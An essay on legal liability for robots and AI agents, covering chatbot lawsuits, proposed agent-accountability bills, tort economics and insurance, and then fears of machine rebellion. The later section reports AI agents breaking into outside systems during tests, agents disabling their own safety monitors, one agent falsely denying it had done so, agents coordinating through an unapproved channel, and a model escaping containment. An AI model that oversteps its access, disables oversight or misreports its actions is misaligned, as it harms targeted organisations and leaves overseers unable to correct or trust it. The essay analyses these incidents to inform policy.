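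This is an argument about moral responsibility, and legal liability doesn't always follow it. An employer pays for an employee's mistake that no manager could have foreseen, and in many countries the keeper of a tiger pays if it bites someone, even if the cage was strong. Lawmakers can treat learning machines the same way. The laundry robot's maker may have to pay for the injury to the child's arm even if no engineer could have predicted the accident, in which case her parents' main problem is proving their claim.

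Some harms go uncompensated because nobody is liable, however good the evidence. The clearest case under the European Union's directive is a defect that nobody could have discovered, given the state of science, while the maker controlled the product. The maker is then exempt, and if the owners were careful too, the child may get nothing. Lawmakers chose to allow this exemption, and countries may abolish it. Covington lists nine that have kept it or plan to, including Germany and Sweden, while Finland's bill leaves it out. So if a learned program had such a defect, the maker would have to compensate the child in Finland but not in Sweden. Countries may also set up funds for victims when nobody is liable or the liable company is insolvent.

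A robot may also hurt someone without being defective. If it is as safe as people are entitled to expect, and still knocks over a child once in ten million hours, the child may have no claim. The same is true if a careful adult trips and falls on her, so this gap is not unique to machines.

Criminal law fits Matthias's description better, because it usually requires a guilty state of mind. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the need to prove intent could limit the use of hacking laws against AI companies. If an agent breaks into a hospital's network and no human wanted it to, there may be no one to convict. Ohm thought that ordinary civil law was flexible enough to provide some accountability. On the whole, the gap in compensation is narrow and mostly a matter of legislative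 choice, but the gap in criminal responsibility is real. A strict liability rule can make a company pay, but it doesn't establish whether anyone deserved blame, which was Matthias's question.

### The chatbot cases

Lawsuits over chatbots are testing these rules on machines without bodies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother in Florida sued the company behind Character.AI, a service for talking to fictional characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in 2024. He had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots. The company argued that free speech protected what the chatbot wrote.

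In May 2025 the judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the case to go ahead. She was not prepared at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. She also treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in conversations. This mattered because American courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical things.

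Reason (2025) wrote that *Garcia* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, which also concerns a teenager's suicide, could soon clarify whether AI companies owe users a duty of care. *Garcia* won't, because Character.AI and Google, the other main defendant, agreed to settle in January 2026. The family avoided a trial, but no jury decided whether the design was defective, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, which other judges are free to reject.

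Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, alleging that ChatGPT is a dangerous product that contributed to mass shootings and suicides. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that the state wants to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable, and that more than 20 suits were then pending against the company. Courts have rejected chatbot companies' attempts to use Section 230, the statute that shields websites from liability for what their users post. This defence is weaker for a chatbot company because its own product writes the text.

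On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) explain in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the main charge is that OpenAI told the public its products were safe when they were harmful. A state that proves deception generally doesn't have to show that ChatGPT caused any particular death, which makes these cases easier to win than a bereaved family's. However, the penalties usually go mainly to the state. Iowa also brought a claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

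Families and users are suing mainly in California, where the courts have combined many of their cases into one proceeding, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents many of the plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who killed himself. His family's lawyers say months of philosophical conversations had convinced him that life was suffering. In the other two, adults say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and that they are now recovering.

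These cases raise the claim that imitating a human is itself a harmful design, an issue that hardly arises with factory robots. The states argue that OpenAI's models manipulate users, keep them talking and make them dependent by flattering them and mimicking human emotion. Tech Justice Law likewise blames design defects that exploit users' vulnerabilities. On this view, a chatbot can be defective even if every sentence it writes is harmless by itself, because the danger comes from a relationship that builds up over months.

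OpenAI disputes this. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in June 2025 that the company wanted ChatGPT to be warm without seeking emotional bonds with users. In *Raine*, OpenAI answered that the boy had misused ChatGPT and broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In response to the October suits, it said that its protections for young users lead the industry and that it wants to work with the states on policies for all companies.

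The plaintiffs seem to have a good argument about design. A company chooses how warm its chatbot is and can change that quickly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because the updated model flattered users too much. As with the laundry robot, the earlier version was an alternative design. The terms of use are a weak defense where the company could foresee that teenagers would ignore them. But a jury would also have to weigh the benefits of warmth, since many people want a kind reply when they are lonely.

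Causation is harder to prove. Suicide usually has several causes, and nobody can test whether a boy would have lived if his chatbot had been colder during his last three months. Experts could show that a design raises the risk across many users, but a family has to prove that it caused one user's death. It is also unclear whether Conway's distinction between design and ideas will hold, because a chatbot expresses its warmth in words. Juries have reached verdicts on driver-assistance systems, but none appears to have decided one of these chatbot cases yet.

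### Proposals for agents

After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, Altman suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own, according to Stanciuc.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, went further that autumn with the AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced around the time of Hawley's 30 September hearing on rogue agents. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, reports that they have introduced the bill. It would amend the main federal anti-hacking law so that both operators and developers could face civil and criminal penalties. A Taiwanese news report, 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, gives the two tests for liability. An operator would be liable for knowingly letting an agent cause hacking damage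 recklessly. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

This would largely close the gap over intent, because prosecutors would no longer have to show that a developer wanted the break-in. Knowledge should be easy to prove against the leading companies, which test their models' hacking skills and publish results. The two sides would argue in court about which precautions were reasonable, so for developers the bill is closer to negligence than to strict liability. Prison is a severe penalty for what may amount to carelessness, and courts would probably read the test narrowly in criminal cases.

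LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that Ohm proposed letting consumers sue over agents' cyberattacks and going beyond negligence by making developers and deployers strictly liable when an attack leads to serious injury or death. If an agent shut down a hospital and a patient died, the family would not need to show that anyone had been careless. They would still have to prove that the shutdown killed the patient and that a particular company's agent was responsible, which may be difficult if the agent hid evidence of what it did.

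An earlier Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability to AI systems generally, whereas Conway's decision covered only one case. Private citizens and federal and state attorneys general could sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings, according to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee. In the House, Lori Trahan has proposed the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to Wu (2026) in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*.

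At the hearing, several of Hawley's fellow Republicans worried more about falling behind China. According to Roll Call, the White House had just persuaded AI executives to sign safety commitments that President Trump called "morally binding". A victim can't sue to enforce a moral commitment, but a lawyer might use it as evidence of what the company considered reasonable.

Congress could also reduce liability. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a September draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies but override state AI laws. *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (Reuters, 2026) reports that the draft would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The chatbot suits rely mostly on general state law about products, negligence and deception.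 A narrow override would leave that law in place, but a broad one could end many of the suits before a jury hears the evidence.

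## Whether the threat of paying makes machines safer

A company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. The strength of that reason depends on how much of the harm the company will ever pay for, and on whether buyers or regulators already make it careful.

### When a precaution is worth buying

Suppose a $200 part makes a home robot less likely to hit people and wears out after a year. It cuts the yearly chance of an injury worth $500,000 from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 5,000. Then

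- expected harm without the part: $500,000 / 1,000 = $500
- expected harm with the part: $500,000 / 5,000 = $100

A maker that pays for all the harm its machines do will, out of self-interest, fit a $200 part that avoids $400 of harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, gives the general rule. If x is spending on care and p(x) is the chance of an accident that does harm h, the best level of care minimises x + p(x)h. This sum is also the maker's own cost if it always pays h.

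Companies rarely pay for all of it. If the maker pays for a fraction q, the part saves it $400 × q, which covers the cost only if q is at least one half. Small leaks add up. If 70% of victims make a claim, 80% of those win, and the winners recover 85% of their loss, then

q = 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.48

and the maker leaves the part out. If the part lasted five years, it would avoid $2,000 of harm and be worth buying even at q = 10%. The threat of paying therefore produces cheap precautions much more reliably than expensive ones.

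All this assumes strict liability. Under negligence, a maker that takes reasonable care pays nothing. If courts think it careless to leave the part out, fitting it saves the maker the whole $500 × q, so the part is worth buying once q exceeds 40%. But Shavell points out that negligence covers only what a court can observe. A court would notice a missing part but would struggle to say how many hours of simulated falls a careful company should run.

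A negligence rule also does nothing to limit the number of robots. Even with the part, each robot causes $100 of expected harm a year, and a careful maker doesn't pay for it. The price is therefore too low, and some people buy robots that are worth less to them than the full cost. Under strict liability, the price includes the $100.

Buyers could in principle give makers a reason to build safer robots, because if they knew the risk of each model, they would pay extra for one that was less likely to hurt them. But Shavell shows that if buyers know only the average risk of all home robots, no maker can charge more for fitting the safety part, so without liability nobody fits it. Even well-informed buyers may not pay much to protect people outside the household, such as a visiting child.

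### Dividing the bill between owner and maker

The threat of paying damages can't deter a robot, so the law has to direct that threat at the people around it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots I*, worry about accidents in which a robot meets a situation its designers didn't anticipate. A court may not count the robot's failure to handle that situation as a defect, in which case the maker has little reason to prepare the robot for more situations.

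A companion paper uses an economic model to design a rule that combines negligence with strict liability. A careless owner or victim bears the loss, and the maker pays for accidents that happen even though everyone was careful. This gives owners a reason to heed warnings and the maker a reason to keep improving the robot. If a robot with careful owners broke a visiting child's arm, the maker would pay, and nobody would have to prove that the software was defective.

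It is hard to decide what counts as a careful owner, and makers can exploit this. Guerra and colleagues describe how airlines, rather than autopilot makers, came to pay for aircraft autopilot accidents. Pilots have a duty to watch the system and take over if it becomes unsafe, and the makers wrote careful disclaimers and fought almost every claim. A robot company could similarly tell owners to supervise their robot at all times, knowing that few would, and then blame them for the accident. The proposed rule would work only if courts disregarded instructions that no ordinary household could follow.

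### Liability compared with regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) compares liability with regulation using four factors. Liability works better when companies know more about the risk than the government does, because they can choose the precautions themselves. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm, or when they would often escape a lawsuit. Liability usually has lower administrative costs, because courts spend nothing until somebody is hurt, while inspectors have to check careful companies too.

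| Factor | Home robot | Companion chatbot | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk | Mostly the maker, though a laboratory can test the body | The developer, which can study the conversations | The developer, but nobody knows it well |
| Can the company pay? | Usually, for a single injury | Large developers can | Not for a catastrophe |
| Can it escape a lawsuit? | Often for small injuries, seldom for serious ones | Often, because the harm builds up slowly and in private | Often, because attacks are hard to trace |
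| Cost of using the courts | High compared with most injuries | High, because each family must prove causation | High, but small compared with a catastrophe |

An injury caused by a home robot is the case closest to an ordinary accident. The victim knows what hit them, and paying damages for a broken arm won't bankrupt the maker. But many victims won't find a broken arm worth suing over, which is a good reason to require tests of how much force the robot uses and how easily it falls. Liability can cover the many household situations that no test includes.

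The developer of a companion chatbot is far better placed than a regulator to see which designs make users dependent. But it is also likely to escape paying damages, because a lonely user who talks to the chatbot for eight hours a day may not think of himself as a victim.

Agents do badly on nearly every factor. The legal scholar Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes how requiring victims to prove causation can even reward developers for making the riskier choice. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log how people use it. Publishing the model for anyone to download is more dangerous, but it makes the developer harder to sue, because the victims of a cyberattack may never be able to show which model the attacker used.

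But a regulator may not know enough to replace the courts. Shavell's (1984) *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* assumes that regulators misjudge risks and that companies sometimes escape paying, and finds that combining liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. For an agent, a regulator might require a few basic precautions, such as containment during tests, and rely on the threat of lawsuits to encourage precautions that only the developer knows about.

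### Harm larger than the company

A company that cannot pay the damages a court would award is *judgment-proof*. Suppose a company with assets of $100 million runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $10 billion of harm. Better containment would cut the chance to 0.1%. Then

- expected harm avoided: $10 billion × 0.9% = $90 million a year
- expected loss the company avoids: $100 million × 0.9% = $900,000 a year

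The company will spend at most $900,000 a year on containment that is worth $90 million to everyone else. It also has no financial reason to care whether the disaster costs $10 billion or $50 billion, because it loses everything either way.

Ramakrishnan argues that when a company could cause more harm than it can pay for, negligence works better than strict liability, because a careful company can hope to avoid paying altogether. In his example, a developer with $5 billion of assets might cause $200 billion of harm and can choose between safety regimes. The table adds the cost of each regime to the expected losses.

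| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Total cost to society | Total cost to the company under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $4,000 million | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2,010 million | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1,050 million | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive regime would be best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic one. Under a negligence rule, if the company expects a jury to accept the advanced regime as reasonable care, it upgrades to that regime, because spending $50 million and owing nothing costs less than $60 million.

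But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive regime as careful, meeting the standard would cost $200 million, and the company would rather spend $10 million and risk bankruptcy. Negligence therefore helps in this example but doesn't lead the company to adopt the best regime, and a stricter standard can lead it to take less care. Ramakrishnan is probably too optimistic here, although he accepts that liability alone is inadequate and calls for regulation before release.

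### Making the company face the whole loss

Compulsory insurance is one way to fix this. A company with $100 million of assets won't voluntarily buy $10 billion of cover, because 99% of the cover would be for losses it would never have paid. If the law requires full cover and the insurer charges exactly the expected harm, the premium is $100 million a year without better containment and $10 million with it, so the company has the full $90 million incentive to improve containment.

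Compulsory insurance makes machines safer only if the insurer can tell how good a company's containment is. If it can't, it charges careful and careless companies the same, and Shavell warns that compulsory cover then makes matters worse, because the company no longer risks even its own assets. In that case it might be better to forbid insurance.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil supports requiring companies to carry more insurance for AI systems with more dangerous capabilities, partly because this would give a cautious insurer a say in whether training goes ahead. But some harm is too large for any insurer to cover, and after the worst catastrophes there might be no courts to hear a claim. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), he therefore proposes that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could have been much worse. Companies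 would then pay for the risk of a catastrophe in advance, through these smaller cases. He writes in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* that companies should expect to pay roughly as much as the harm they expect to cause.

In a simplified version, let p be the yearly chance of a catastrophe, H the harm, A the company's assets and r the yearly chance of a near miss. The damages for each near miss should be

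D = p(H − A) / r.

If the agent with better containment has a near miss about once in ten years, this is

0.001 × $9.9 billion / 0.1 = $99 million,

which the company can just afford. If near misses happen only once in a hundred years, D is $990 million and the company is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes that the scheme would work poorly if there were few warnings before a disaster. He also accepts that companies might learn to prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe much less likely, so he would reserve the extra damages for cases where the same precautions reduce both.

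American law is another obstacle. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and they have no precedent for basing such damages on a disaster that didn't happen. Weil thinks a change is more likely to come from legislatures than from courts.

It would also be very hard to estimate p. In a commentary for LawAI, Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" but replies that every programme to reduce AI risk depends on some such estimate. The reply is only partly convincing, because a regulator can require a sensible precaution with a rough idea of the risk, but a court has to name a sum. If its estimate of p is ten times too high, the award will be ten times too high as well.

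Oxford Law Blogs (2025) describes another solution, in which rival AI companies together cover whatever the responsible company can't pay. Riskier companies would pay larger shares, and a formula could estimate each company's risk from measures such as computing power and revenue. This would raise much more money than one company has. However, if the formula used only those two measures, a company could reduce its share by shrinking but not by becoming more careful.

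### Do lawsuits make products safer?

In 2010 Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* that lawsuits may add little to the safety of widely sold products. Buyers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set minimum standards, so a maker may have taken every worthwhile precaution before anybody sues. They drew on studies of cars, small aircraft and vaccines, which had found no clear sign that liability improved safety.

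John Goldberg and Benjamin Zipursky replied the same year. According to Calo (2011), in *Open Robotics*, they criticised the evidence behind this scepticism and argued that lawsuits, markets and regulators influence one another. Ramakrishnan cites research in which lawyers' investigations helped to start car recalls. If Congress abolished product liability, regulators and buyers would probably react more slowly to the next dangerous car, because nobody would have been paid to uncover the company's internal documents. So liability may seem to add little when the other pressures are held fixed, but still matter over several years.

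Even if Polinsky and Shavell are right about cars, their argument is weaker for human-like machines. Few people have owned a home humanoid, so buyers have no long record to consult, and American regulators don't test these robots before sale. Chatbots are widely sold, but users can't easily see the risk of becoming dependent on them.

The chatbot suits offer some evidence that liability changes machines. OpenAI announced parental controls in September 2025, about a week after the family of Adam Raine sued it over his suicide. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its characters that November, while bereaved families were suing it. Ramakrishnan notes that several developers now monitor for signs of distress. Politicians and journalists were also asking for similar changes, so the suits may not be the only cause, but the timing suggests that they contributed.

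Lawsuits can also make a company less willing to look for danger. If it tests a model, finds a risk and writes it down, it creates evidence that it knew, which may later support punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks this problem is especially serious for AI, because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do. Strict liability wouldn't solve it, since evidence of guilt would still increase awards and test results would still help victims prove causation. A legal duty to test and publish would address the problem more directly.

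Liability can also reduce innovation by driving away suppliers. Around 1990, patients with failed jaw and breast implants began to sue the large chemical companies that supplied materials for implants. These companies earned little from implants and could lose a great deal in court, so several stopped supplying implant makers. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices and found that implant patents fell by roughly a third.

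Something similar could happen to robots if a company that sells motors or AI models to many industries decided that humanoids brought in too little money to justify the lawsuits. But a fall in patents doesn't show that patients were worse off overall, since some of the lost implants might have been dangerous. In a separate study, Galasso and Luo found that American states that limited the liability of doctors and hospitals saw fewer new patents for medical devices. This suggests that liability can also encourage some kinds of invention, probably because doctors who fear lawsuits will pay for safer equipment.

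### Immunity for open robots

Calo argued that liability could restrict open robots too much. The owner of an open robot can install other people's programs and add new parts, as with a personal computer. A closed robot, such as a robot vacuum cleaner, does one job with its maker's own software. Calo expected open robots to produce much faster innovation than closed ones, as open computers had.

American courts have protected the computer industry by refusing to award damages in tort for purely financial losses, so nobody can sue a computer maker over a lost essay. That protection does not apply when a machine breaks someone's arm. An open robot has no set use and is built to be modified, so its maker can also hardly use the usual defences that the owner misused or modified it. Calo feared that one or two prominent cases would drive nearly every serious company to build closed robots.

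Calo proposed that Congress bar lawsuits against the makers of open robots when an injury results from how the owner chose to use the robot, third-party software, or the owner's changes to its body. If a gardening program from another company made a robot break a neighbour's fence, the neighbour couldn't sue the robot's maker. The maker would remain liable for its own software on an unmodified robot, and for accidents caused entirely by careless design of the basic machine. Software companies would get no immunity. Owners might have to carry insurance, with more cover for robots that are stronger, more mobile or more autonomous. Calo compared the plan to the laws that protect gun makers and websites from suits over what their customers do, and suggested revisiting it once the industry had grown.

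The legal scholar F. Patrick Hubbard objected in 2014 that existing liability law already strikes a reasonable balance between safety and innovation. The $200 part suggests another problem. Suppose it is a force limiter that works whatever program is running, and that 60% of injuries involve other companies' software. With immunity, the maker counts only the other 40%, so the part saves it at most

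0.40 × $400 = $160,

and it leaves the part out. Victims could still sue over careless design, but only if they could show that the design was the entire cause, and here the software contributed too. An exception for protections that the maker could cheaply build into every robot would mostly solve this.

Congress has not passed such an immunity, and open humanoids exist anyway. The Siemens researchers, for example, ran their own program on a Unitree G1. This is still consistent with Calo's theory, because Unitree is Chinese and Calo also warned that robotics might move to countries where it is harder to sue. But it is about as consistent with the view that American companies fell behind for other reasons, such as more expensive components.

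### How insurers pass the threat on

Most companies don't pay damages directly. They pay an insurer, and the threat of liability reaches their engineers as a premium or as a condition in a policy. Suppose an insurer expects to pay for 60% of the harm from home robots and adds 25% for its own costs and profit. The yearly premium per robot would be

- without the part: $500 × 0.60 × 1.25 = $375
- with the part: $100 × 0.60 × 1.25 = $75

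The maker saves $300 by fitting a $200 part, and it saves this every year, whether or not anyone is hurt.

To offer these prices, the insurer has to know that the part cuts injuries by four-fifths. Car insurers have millions of claims to learn from, but hardly any exist for humanoids, and a software update may make last year's claims irrelevant. Without data, an insurer may refuse to cover the risk or charge every maker the same price, which rewards nobody for being careful.

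Some insurers have moved towards refusing to cover harm caused by AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses for general liability policies that exclude injury and damage arising from generative AI. An insurer using such a clause might refuse to pay for an accident caused by a humanoid that uses a language model to make decisions. By contrast, Chinese insurers began selling policies specifically for humanoids in 2025, covering damage to the robot and injuries to other people.

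If insurance excludes robot accidents, a large company has to pay for them itself and so has more reason to prevent them. But a small robot maker may have almost nothing to lose beyond the business itself, and the people its robots injure may get nothing.

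## Fear of machine rebellion

A machine rebels if it pursues an aim its operators did not give it, knows that it is acting against their instructions, and resists their attempts to correct it. Newspapers use the word far more loosely, for almost any machine that does something alarming. The stricter definition separates rebellion from malfunction, misuse and excessive persistence, which are all more common.

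| What the robot does | Kind of trouble | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Throws out medicine because its camera misreads the label | Malfunction | It doesn't know that anything is wrong |
| Opens the back door for a burglar who has stolen the password | Misuse | The aim is the burglar's |
| Breaks open a locked cupboard to reach the bleach | Excessive persistence | The aim is still the family's |
| Disables its off switch, against orders, so that nobody can replace it | Rebellion | It meets all the conditions |

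Excessive persistence is the hardest fault to tell apart from rebellion. Since almost any goal gives a machine a reason to stay switched on, a persistent machine may resist correction in order to achieve an aim its owners gave it. The difference may not matter to someone trying to switch the machine off, but it matters to an engineer because the remedies differ. A persistent machine needs tighter limits on how it may pursue a task, while a rebellious one requires an engineer to find out how it acquired an aim that nobody intended.

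### From Čapek to the Frankenstein complex

The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921. In the play, a company makes artificial workers and sells them all over the world, until they rise up and kill everyone except one builder. A visitor to the factory campaigns for the robots' freedom, an early version of the idea that legal rights could prevent a revolt. The managers keep selling robots even after governments have armed them, and one manager explains that demand determines how many they make.

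Asimov disliked stories in which the machine destroys its maker. He called the fear behind them the Frankenstein complex, after Mary Shelley's 1818 novel. In his own stories, the manufacturer uses the laws of robotics to reassure the public, with limited success. Governments ban robots from most work on Earth, so the company has to sell them for use in space. Fear does restrict the use of robots in these stories, but most of the robots it restricts would have done no harm.

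### Has any machine rebelled?

In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Each model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. Each model was told that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real. It found no aims beyond the assigned task and no attempt to hide their actions or evade oversight. The incidents fail at least the first condition for rebellion, because the models were still doing the exercise.

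It is less clear what the models knew. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour changed little, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. It was also more willing to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answer. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so its behaviour doesn't look much like rebellion.

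Anthropic was judging its own products, and its first account in July was more lenient because it took the models' statements about their beliefs at face value. It has since agreed to give METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access for an independent investigation.

The two cases that OpenAI described on 20 October, reported in ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), are harder to classify. One agent was told not to send messages while it searched the company's chat system, and treated this as a reason to switch off automatic alerts to the security team. The other agent was moving a program and removed its monitor so that the program would match a reference version, then told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards before weakening them.

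OpenAI suggested that its agents might have disabled their safety monitors out of "benign" over-persistence, but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation. The company was still trying to find out whether the models were overzealous in following instructions or had a particular tendency to evade monitoring, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026).

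| Case | An aim of its own? | Knowing disobedience? | Resistance to correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's four break-ins | None found | Unclear for Mythos 5, unlikely for Opus 4.7 | None found |
| OpenAI agent that silenced alerts | Unknown | It apparently thought it had permission | It weakened oversight, but nobody was trying to correct it |
| OpenAI agent that removed its monitor | Unknown | Unclear | It denied what it had done |

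The false denial comes closest to rebellion, because people can't correct something they don't know about. But an agent that misreported its work for a more ordinary reason would have made the same denial. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated over several days through an unapproved message board when they attacked Hugging Face in July. This looks more like the revolt in Čapek's play. Coordination is not part of the definition, though it would make a real rebellion much harder to stop.

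None of these cases is clearly a rebellion. This is only moderately reassuring, because nobody can read a model's aims directly, and once a capable machine is obviously resisting correction, it may be too late to do much about it. So it is reasonable to worry about machines that meet only one or two of the conditions.

### Buyers who refuse

Fear can limit harm even if no machine ever rebels. People may refuse to buy the machines, designers may make them weak and slow, legislators may restrict them, and developers may withhold them.

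A Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025 found that 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. A poll in October 2026 by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that most Americans thought AI was bad for society and opposed more data centres.

These surveys are poor evidence that fear of revolt keeps people from using machines. In Pew's survey, the most common reason people gave for rating AI's risks as high was that it would weaken human skills and relationships. Unease doesn't stop people from using AI either. OpenAI counted 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025.

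With home humanoids, refusal wouldn't yet matter much even if it were widespread. The United States has about 130 million households. If fear put off nine in ten of them, that would still leave

130 million × 0.1 = 13 million

possible customers, far more than all the makers together can supply. For now price, usefulness and factory capacity limit sales. Fear could start to matter once most of the willing households have a robot.

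### Robots that people can overpower

When Elon Musk announced Tesla's humanoid in August 2021, he said that people could "run away from it and most likely overpower it". Tesla gave its weight as 125 pounds and its top speed as 5 miles per hour (2.2 metres per second), which is a slow jog. A healthy adult could outrun it, but a toddler or someone with a walking frame could not.

The promise cost Tesla very little, because the company had no working robot at the time (a dancer in a costume appeared on stage) and few humanoids could move that fast. Engineers have since treated speed as an achievement. In August 2025 a Unitree H1 won the 1,500 metres at a robot sports event in Beijing in about 394 seconds, an average of

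1,500 / 394 ≈ 3.8 m/s,

or 8.5 miles per hour, which many adults couldn't keep up over that distance. That December Tesla published a video of its own robot, now called Optimus, running across a laboratory.

Some makers keep home robots light and soft. 1X's NEO weighs about 30 kg, and tendons move its padded limbs. But 1X presents this as a way to make ordinary contact safe, which would be a good reason for the design even if nobody had heard of a robot revolt. Musk's speed cap seems to have constrained little, because most robots couldn't reach it when he announced it and competitors exceeded it once they could. It also wouldn't help against a software agent, which has no body to overpower.

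### Legislators who restrict

Lawmakers have already acted on the fear of losing control of AI. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 includes a model evading its developer's control among the catastrophic risks that large developers must address. These developers must publish how they manage such risks and report serious incidents.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the Californian and European rules. Its procedures apply to released models and to some that OpenAI uses only internally, because a model might circumvent oversight. Here fear of rebellion extends regulation to machines that no customer has bought, which ordinary product law largely ignores. But the rules mainly require a company to assess and document the danger, so it can comply and continue training.

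Governments can also act more directly. Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. But a government that restricts a model may worry about what people will do with it as much as about the model itself.

President Trump has since ruled out a general slowdown. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China. According to TNW, more than a thousand AI insiders have asked Washington for a mechanism to slow development.

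On 30 November, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI, warning that it might soon begin to improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Burnham indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law. The compact may eventually matter a great deal, because a single country can't slow its foreign competitors, but it doesn't restrict anyone yet.

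### Developers who hold back

The best evidence that fear changes what machines do is that the companies building the most capable models held back several times in 2026.

| When | What the company held back | What prompted it |
|---|---|---|
| By July | OpenAI suspended its staff's access to a model built for long tasks | Failures that its tests had not caught |
| August | OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | An unreleased model had reached outside systems |
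| Late September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model had gained limited internet access |
| November to January | Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model | A decision to raise its standards |

Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast amount of text. Reinforcement learning comes later and rewards the model for completing tasks. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that long tasks are a particular worry because the persistence that helps a model solve hard problems also gives it more opportunities to do something unwanted. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports the August pause.

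The September pause began after a research model found a gap in the filter meant to keep it off the internet. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the company's kill switch also failed. Condon adds that OpenAI promised to resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning.

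KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI barred internet access during the training of its most advanced models and began a campaign to find weaknesses in its own research systems. The pause in training was short, ending on 1 October, but the bar on internet access remained after training resumed. Outside evaluators still found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's systems in October.

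In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), urged AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. According to Parekh, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day, but Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, had already disagreed with it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

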